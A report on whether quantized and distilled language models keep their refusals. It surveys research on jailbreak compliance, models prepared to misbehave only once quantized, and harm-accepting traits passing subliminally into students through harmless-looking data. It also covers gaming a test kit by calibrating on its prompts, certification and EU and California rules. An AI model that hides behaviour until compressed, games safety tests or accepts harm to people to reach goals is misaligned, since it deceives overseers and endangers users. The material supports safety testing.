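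Even accurate margins don't show which way a particular build will shift, because they are measured on the original model and are therefore the same for all of its builds. Kaya's default 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original, while the AWQ build complied with about as many. To predict that difference, a tester would have to run each build on jailbreaks and measure how its margins had moved, which is already a partial safety test.

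Margins are more useful for choosing which prompts to test first, but they don't justify skipping the rest, because confident decisions occasionally flip too. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, one 4-bit build changed 11 of the 18,125 answers (0.06%) in which its original had at least 90% confidence. That rate is low, but someone looking for a jailbreak needs only one prompt that flips a refusal. Someone can also deliberately prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized, so testing only the original is not enough.

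## Why distilled models are a different case

Differential verification, proof reuse and predictions from decision margins all rely on the model being tested being a slightly altered copy of its original. A distilled model has its own weights and often a different number of layers, so testers have no small weight difference to measure or bound.

### Equivalence without matching weights

Difference tracking can fail even when two networks have the same layers. Suppose the teacher computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with one hidden neuron for each term, and the student has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Both networks output x, but a tool that pairs neurons by position compares ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x). For x between −1 and 1, ReluDiff's rules with plain number ranges limit the difference between the outputs only to 6, while analyzing each network separately limits it to 2. Reordering the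 neurons would solve this example, but a trained student's neurons usually don't correspond one to one with its teacher's. Teuber and colleagues noted in 2021 that difference tracking doesn't work at all when the two networks have different structures.

Methods that encode both networks in one problem, as MILPEquiv does, don't need the neurons in one network to match those in the other. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) cite distillation as one reason to develop such methods. They write every neuron as a logical constraint and use a solver to search for an input on which the two networks' outputs disagree.

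The computation needed rises quickly with network size. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared networks with one hidden layer to networks with two, on a laptop with a ten-minute limit. Of eight pairs that classify ten-bit strings, they proved top-1 equivalence for only one, which took 182 seconds and had 35 hidden neurons in one network and 30 in the other. There are only 1,024 such strings, so running both networks on every string would be much faster. On five pairs of digit-recognition networks, the solver found top-1 counterexamples for four, each within two minutes, and ran out of memory on the fifth. It also ran out of time comparing a digit-recognition network with a copy in which only two of the 7,960 parameters had been changed.

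A developer can instead choose a student that is easy to verify. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) describes a tool that distills a network into a student that existing verifiers can handle. Any proof is then about the student's own behavior and doesn't require the teacher. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces a hard-to-encode part of a model with a simpler surrogate and checks that the two agree on every input in a finite set. Neither approach comes close to covering all the prompts a chat model could receive.

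Paired tests still work for distilled models, because they use only the labels on the two models' replies. They will often need more prompts, since a student's labels are likely to differ from its teacher's more often than a quantized build's differ from its original's. Showing equivalence within three percentage points takes about 950 prompts if the labels differ on 10% of prompts, and 2,870 if they differ on 30%.

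The tester also has to choose what to compare the student with. Many students were finished chat models before distillation. Comparing such a student with its teacher shows whether it behaves like the teacher, and comparing it with its own earlier version shows what distillation changed.

### What a student has a reason to keep

Distillation adjusts the student to reduce

the average, over the training prompts x, of the distance between the teacher's output on x and the student's output on x.

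Prompts outside the training set don't affect this average. If no training prompt asks how to make a nerve agent, a student that always explains how can score as well as a student that always refuses. The student may still generalize from related examples and refuse, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls distillation a "lossy projection" because training makes the student match its teacher only on the outputs compared and the prompts used, and leaves everything else loosely constrained or free. A student may therefore match its teacher's benchmark score but refuse different requests. In one test Wang cites, distilled code models showed behavioral discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy scores had missed.

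Sampled text also gives the student less information than the teacher's probabilities do. Suppose the teacher complies with a certain kind of harmful request 10% of the time, and the training set has one reply per prompt. About one in ten of these prompts will then have a compliant reply as the correct answer. The student can learn the 90% refusal rate only by averaging over many similar prompts, whereas the teacher's probabilities show the split between refusing and complying on each prompt.

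### Refusals from a strong teacher

Including harmful prompts in the training set doesn't guarantee a safer student. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to teach three chat models to resist jailbreaks in many languages. They sent about 28,000 prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained the students on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, six of them absent from the training set. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these test prompts. The students gave unsafe replies at these rates:

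| Student | Before distillation | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all the replies made Gemma and Qwen significantly less safe. Llama's increase in unsafe replies could have been due to chance, but it also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies and fewer safe ones. The researchers had trained only LoRA adapters, which are small tables of weights added to a model. Training all of Gemma's weights instead gave a similar rate of unsafe replies, 19.8%, so the adapters weren't the cause.

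Zhang and colleagues propose three causes. First, the teacher often discussed sensitive topics carefully instead of refusing, and a student may learn to discuss such topics without learning to be careful. A model judge put 33.1% of the teacher's replies in this borderline category. Second, the students may have amplified weaknesses the teacher already had. Third, training on a narrow task may have overwritten earlier abilities and safety training. The students' scores on school math problems fell by about 5 to 8 points, which fits this third explanation.

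Only the borderline data was tested directly. Removing it made Llama and Qwen safer than before distillation and more than halved the damage to Gemma. The smaller training set may explain part of the improvement. But math scores stayed about as low as they were with the borderline data included, so a general reduction in forgetting probably doesn't explain it.

The last Llama student gave fewer than half as many unsafe replies as it had before distillation, but almost twice as many as its teacher, so whether it "kept" safety depends on which of the two it is compared with.

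### Harmless training data

Distillation can weaken refusal even when the training data contain nothing sensitive. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models from larger models in the same families, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. The training signal came equally from reference answers and the teacher's probabilities.

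They varied whether the training text included the chat template, the markers that chat software puts around each message to show who is speaking. They then tested every student with the template, the way most users would run it. The table shows attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Trained without template | Trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
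| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that safety training links refusal to the template's markers, and that many harmless examples in the same format weaken that link. Leaving the template out of training protected Qwen and mostly protected Gemma, but Llama's HarmBench rate still more than doubled. Students trained without the template also gained less on ordinary tasks from distillation. The protection also depended on whether prompts used the template. The Gemma student trained without it complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts sent without it, compared with 19.9% before distillation.

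They conclude that using the template on the student's side causes most of the damage. Their results better fit another explanation, that the damage is greatest when both models use the template. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate was 51.4% when both used it, 18.3% when only the student did and 16.9% when only the teacher did. Mismatched formats may limit how much the student learns from the teacher.

Their measurements give another reason not to use the refusal direction as a proxy. In the Llama student trained without the template, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the starting model's, despite the large rise on HarmBench.

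### Distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek made some of the most widely used distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models on text written by its reasoning model R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave unsafe replies more than 20% of the time without a separate risk control system and about 10% of the time with it. A model distilled from R1 doesn't come with that system, so R1's safety as a hosted service is the wrong baseline for it.

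The teacher's measured safety also depends on the test. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that R1 refused only 67.6% of risky questions, but that none of its replies were harmful.

Students of the same teacher also differ, so a good result for one R1 student is weak evidence about another. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested the distilled models alongside the undistilled models they were based on. Among the students, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was generally the best at refusing, ahead of a Llama model more than twice its size. The smallest, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, had the worst score for harmlessness.

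Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so refusal can also fail during the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of the reasoning largely determined whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused. Opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different decisions. The pattern also appeared in a Qwen student of R1, but in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. Testing these students therefore requires several sampled replies per prompt, because each run includes only one opening sentence.

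### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except properly formatted numbers, then trained a student on the lists. After training, the student named that animal as its favorite more often.

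Their explanation starts from the case in which the teacher and student begin with the same weights. Take a model with a single output, w·x, and suppose the teacher's weights have changed from w to w + Δ. If the student still has weights w, one training step on the teacher's output for input x changes them by

η(Δ·x)x,

where η is the size of the step. The part of this change that points along Δ is proportional to (Δ·x)², which is never negative. Whatever the input, the step can't move the student away from the teacher, and it usually moves it closer. Since Δ includes the trait, lists of numbers can carry some of it. In large networks this holds only approximately and for small steps.

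If the models start from unrelated weights, the argument no longer applies, but some transfer still occurs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many small students trained on numbers with control students. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students preferred the animal more strongly than any control did, and the preference of those students rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the original training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

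Tang and colleagues found that it mattered much less whether the teacher and student shared a starting point when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With this method, one preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. They used mostly very small models and harmless preferences, so the size of the effect in commercial models is uncertain.

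In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so "artifact" is too strong a word. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the hidden instructions placed before a conversation. One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. A tester who uses the wrong system prompt could therefore miss a trait that users will see.

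### From favorite animals to harmful decisions

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested a more important trait, the willingness to accept harm to people to meet a business goal. Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original and one less willing. Both versions and the original answered the same science and technology questions, and the researchers trained student models on only the correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then gave the students scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal only by risking harm to people, and measured how often the students avoided the harm.

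| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Granite comes from a different developer, IBM, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point. The effect was weaker when the teachers were based on a Mistral model, and Granite then showed almost no difference from one teacher to another. The teachers didn't consistently change the students' scores for refusing harmful requests, so an ordinary refusal test would probably have missed the effect.

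*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for models that use software tools. After training on filtered data from an unsafe teacher, students behaved unsafely 34.3 percentage points more often in one setting and 20.0 points more often than a control group in another. The results varied greatly between training runs. The students' scores on general knowledge and math stayed close to the baseline, so a capability test would not have revealed the problem either.

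### Why checking the training data is not enough

Searching the training data can find harmful requests, bad advice and missing refusals, but it can't show that a student trained on the data will be safe, because each example may look harmless. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn to match how often the teacher used each number. No single list was suspicious, but the frequencies still carried 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

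Cleaning the data helps only partly. Tang and Yen located the positions where their harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have chosen different next tokens. These positions made up about 2% of the text and often fell in ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of training narrowed the gap between the two teachers' students by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the gap. Later training with direct preference optimization raised harm avoidance, but the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student still avoided harm less often (39.3%) than the unmodified teacher's student (52.1%). But supervised safety training, in which the student imitates example replies, cut harm avoidance to about 3% in both these students.

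Given these results, evidence about a student should include its teacher's identity and history. Testing the teacher helps, but Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) therefore advises developers to run adversarial safety tests on the student itself, even when its training data look harmless.

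A developer can also test the distillation process. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which the developer gives a teacher model a known property, trains a student only on the teacher's outputs for unrelated prompts, and checks whether the student acquires the property. If it does, the process can also transmit properties that nobody deliberately gave the teacher.

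### When distillation helps

The same mechanisms can improve a student. Tang and Yen trained three students on a harm-avoiding Qwen teacher's answers to science questions alone, and all three avoided harm more often than before. They also became less willing to take useful actions that carried no risk to people. Zhang and colleagues' simple refusals also helped two students, and training one of Dhoka and colleagues' pruned models on the original model's replies restored its refusal behavior. In *UNICOMP*, one distilled Qwen model kept nearly all of its truthfulness and improved on fairness.

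Distillation could also make unlearning more durable. Quantization can bring back removed knowledge because unlearning changes the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. A student that starts from random weights and learns only from the unlearned teacher's replies has no earlier knowledge for rounding to restore, so it should lack the removed facts unless the replies still reveal them. This advantage disappears if the student starts from a model that already knows the facts, as many students do. Traits can also pass through data that never mentions them, so the developer still has to test the student for the removed knowledge before and after quantization.

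## What a certificate could state and what rules require

A certificate states that a named build has a named property, and gives the conditions and the strength of the evidence. Nobody can yet prove that a compressed chat model refuses the same requests as the original, so a certificate about refusal has to rest on a test.

### What to name

A certificate should identify a build by its cryptographic hash, because a model's name and bit count aren't enough to identify it. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a different code. The certificate should also record the quantizer's version and settings and the calibration sample. Singh made 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ builds with five random draws from the same calibration text, and compared their accuracy in eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, changing the draw reversed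 which method scored higher.

The hash doesn't show how a server runs the file, so the certificate also needs to state the serving software, the precision of the arithmetic and the cache, the chat template, the system prompt and the decoding settings. It needs to give the property it certifies, the prompts, the margin, the confidence level and the judge's error rates. A certificate based on a proof would give the input region and the value of ε or δ instead of the prompts and the margin, and would state whether the proof covers rounded arithmetic.

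Here is a sample certificate for a fictional build, based on a paired test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | Heron-8B, 16-bit, hash 41d0…7be2 |
| Build | Heron-8B-Q4, hash 9f3c…e21a |
| Compression | GPTQ 2.3, 4 bits, groups of 128; input and output tables kept at 16 bits; 5.8 bits per weight measured; calibration sample published |
| Serving | Relay 4.1 on a named graphics processor; 16-bit arithmetic and cache; no adapters |
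| Prompt format and decoding | Heron chat template, no system prompt, temperature 0.7, one reply per prompt |
| Property | Rates of complying with harmful requests and refusing safe ones both within 3 points of the original's |
| Prompts | 2,000 harmful and 1,200 safe requests, in English, one message each, drawn at random from a named collection |
| Judge | Named model and instructions; recognizes 90% of compliant replies and mistakes 4% of refusals for compliance, for both models |
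| Margin | 2.5 points in the judge's labels, set before the test |
| Harmful requests | Original complied with 160, build with 184; 96 changed to compliance, 72 to refusal; shift +1.2 points, 90% interval 0.1 to 2.3 |
| Safe requests | Original refused 60, build 66; 30 changed to refusal, 24 to compliance; shift +0.5 points, 90% interval −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Result | Equivalent within the margin on both measures, with a 5% error rate for each |
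| Builds tested | One |

With these error rates, a true shift of three points appears as 2.6 points in the judge's labels, so the tester rounded down and set the margin for those labels at 2.5.

The build passes, but it probably complies with more harmful requests than the original. Correcting for the judge's errors gives true compliance rates of about 4.7% for the original and 6.0% for the build, an increase of roughly 30%. At the top of the interval, the build's rate would be 7.3%. Whether that is acceptable depends on which requests it complies with, and the overall result doesn't show this. If 100 of the 2,000 requests concern weapons and account for the whole net increase of 24, compliance with weapons requests has risen by 24 percentage points.

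The certificate also does not establish how the build responds to jailbreaks, to other languages or in long conversations, or whether it has become less honest or more biased. It provides no evidence that the original model was safe enough.

### When a certificate lapses

A certificate lapses when any condition listed in it changes. A new version of the quantizer usually produces a different file, so anyone who compares hashes will notice.

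Other changes leave the file as it was. A different serving program may round the cache, which can remove many of a model's refusals. A company may add its own system prompt or fine-tune the model with an adapter, which some programs load alongside the unchanged weights. In each case the hash still matches, but the test results no longer apply.

Some changes to a certified model don't require a full retest. If someone repackages the build with lossless compression, the hash changes, but a tester can restore the weights, confirm that they equal the certified ones, and then check only the new serving software. New jailbreaks make an old test less informative without making the certificate false, so a certificate should carry a date.

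### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet these duties. Several provisions in its safety chapter are relevant to quantization and distillation, though the chapter doesn't name either.

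The chapter counts many versions as one model, including any that people use widely. A developer that serves a 4-bit build to most of its customers therefore shouldn't assess only the 16-bit original. Its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, has to describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ. It also has to give the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold, much like a certificate's lapse conditions. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines that argument, it has to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. But it first has to judge whether the change is material, which is hard to do without testing the build.

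The chapter also reduces some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, the developer has to show that:

1. it foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
2. the new model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks, within "a negligible margin of error";
3. no known difference between the models, for example in their safety mitigations, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

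*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with three sibling models trained at the same time. In this example, the developer shows that one model is safe and applies similar mitigations to another.

A compressed version could qualify, because the original model can serve as the reference once it has been fully assessed. A developer may not need the clause for its own quantized build. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), interprets the Commission's guidelines to mean that the original provider's later changes are part of the same model's life cycle. The clause matters more for a distilled student that the developer releases as a separate model.

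The second condition offers little protection against lost refusals. It appears to concern capability, so a lower score counts in the new model's favor, and a build that had become both less capable and less likely to refuse would meet it. That leaves the third condition to exclude such a build. Compression is a known difference, and published tests have found that some compressed builds refuse much less often, so an increase in risk is foreseeable. On that reading, a developer needs to test refusals directly before relying on the clause. The code doesn't state this explicitly, and it gives no number for a "negligible" margin.

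The Commission's separate guidelines name compressed models. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the computation total for a quantized or distilled version must include what went into the original. A smaller version of a large general-purpose model therefore remains a general-purpose model under the Act.

Volunteers who quantize other developers' models are mostly exempt. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Quantization uses far less. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a volunteer quantizes it by running 300,000 tokens of calibration text through it. Training takes about six operations per weight and token, and running the model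 takes about two, so the calibration run uses a hundred-millionth of the original computation. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can impose fines from 2 August 2026.

A threshold based on behavior would fit compression better than one based on computation. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission, list quantization, pruning and distillation among the changes that affect behavior. They propose scoring both models on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences:

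distance = Σ |original's level − modified model's level|.

Regulators could treat a modified model as new if the distance between its capability profile and the original's exceeds some threshold, which the study leaves to policymakers. A more basic gap for safety is that the profile doesn't include refusal, so a build that kept every capability but stopped refusing would have a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding tendencies to the profile in later work.

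### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this kind or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they decide what qualifies. One company could rule that quantization never counts, while another could count any build whose refusal rate shifts by more than three points.

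These large developers also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The summary doesn't have to state the precision of the model tested. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company might break that rule if it knew its 4-bit build refused fewer harmful requests than the original model, but presented the original's results as the build's.

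*More on SB 53*, a commentary, objects that the bill doesn't make clear whose modifications count. The enacted text places the duty to report on a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a volunteer who only quantizes one is probably outside the law.

The law may not cover a distilled student either. It counts the computation for a model's original training and for later changes to it, but doesn't mention the computation that went into a teacher. A student that starts from a small model could therefore stay below the threshold even if its teacher is far above it. But under the EU guidelines, as DLA Piper describes them, the teacher's computation counts.

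### What publishers disclose

Singh audited 16 claims of equivalence from research papers, official model cards for quantized builds and serving software documentation. No source published item-by-item results for the tasks its claim rested on, though three did so for other tasks. Five reported too little for a reader to assess the claim at all. The audit covered accuracy in a small sample, so it doesn't show how often official quantized releases come with safety results. Ferrara observes that reports on heavily compressed builds tend to cover capabilities across many benchmarks, with less attention to safety and bias.

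Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should declare a margin, run a paired test against it, report churn next to the net change, compare the number of test items with the number required, and release the result for each item. Most of this requires no extra testing, because the same run produces the figures. Releasing results for each item needs some care in safety tests, since compliant replies to harmful requests may themselves be dangerous. A developer could publish only the label for each numbered prompt, which is enough for others to recalculate the net change and the churn.

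### Ferrara's proposals

In the Tech Policy Press essay, Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested. Evaluations should therefore record the precision and configuration they tested, and developers should retest quantized builds for bias in open-ended answers. Any test suite used for certification should include long open-ended answers in more than one language. Ferrara also warns against laws that require a particular remedy, because a remedy that works on one model family may fail on another.

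One argument in the essay is wrong. Ferrara writes that precision labels understate how much a build has been compressed, by a factor of three to 14. The measurements in Ferrara's own paper show that the labels overstate it:

| Qwen3.6-27B build | Bits per weight, measured | Shrinkage the label implies | Actual shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4-bit" | 5.24 | 4 times | 3.1 times |
| "2-bit" | 2.79 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
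| "1-bit" | 1.13 | 16 times | 14.2 times |

The figures three and 14 match the total reduction from 16 bits, not the error in the label. In the builds Ferrara measured, the true number of bits was 11% to 40% higher than the labeled number.

The proposal to record the exact configuration doesn't depend on this argument. The "2-bit" build mixes nine storage types, with about 2.1 bits per weight in some layers and 4.5 in the output table, so neither the label nor the measured average describes it fully.

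### Who would do the testing

An obvious objection is that nobody can retest every build. Volunteers who upload dozens of them have no budget for judges and human labelers.

This is a good argument against testing every build, but not against testing the ones most people use. Longpre and colleagues found that a few repackaging organizations account for a large share of downloads, so testing their popular builds would cover many users. The work is also manageable. Prasad and Pal labeled about 2,000 replies for each configuration they tested, not far below the 3,200 the sample certificate requires from its build.

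Testing could therefore come in tiers:

| Builds | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Every published build | Hash, full settings, a check that it works, and a plain notice if nobody has tested its safety |
| Popular builds and any build that a company serves to customers | A paired test like the one in the sample certificate |
| Builds of models that could help someone cause mass harm | The paired test, attacks adapted to the build, and a retest whenever the served configuration changes |

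A suspicious result on a quick screen could move a build up a tier, but a good result shouldn't exempt a popular build from the paired test. Bit count is a poor basis for the tiers, since some 4-bit builds have lost more refusals than some builds with fewer bits.

Original developers could greatly reduce the work the second tier requires by publishing a test kit with the prompts, the judge's instructions and the original's label for each prompt. A volunteer would then have to run only the build. The developer should hold back some of the prompts, because someone quantizing the model could otherwise calibrate on them and produce a build that refuses those requests and few others.

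Tiers don't stop an attacker from choosing an untested build. If a model's weights are public, an attacker can also fine-tune the original to remove its refusals. For these models, certificates mainly help ordinary users and businesses that want the behavior the developer tested.
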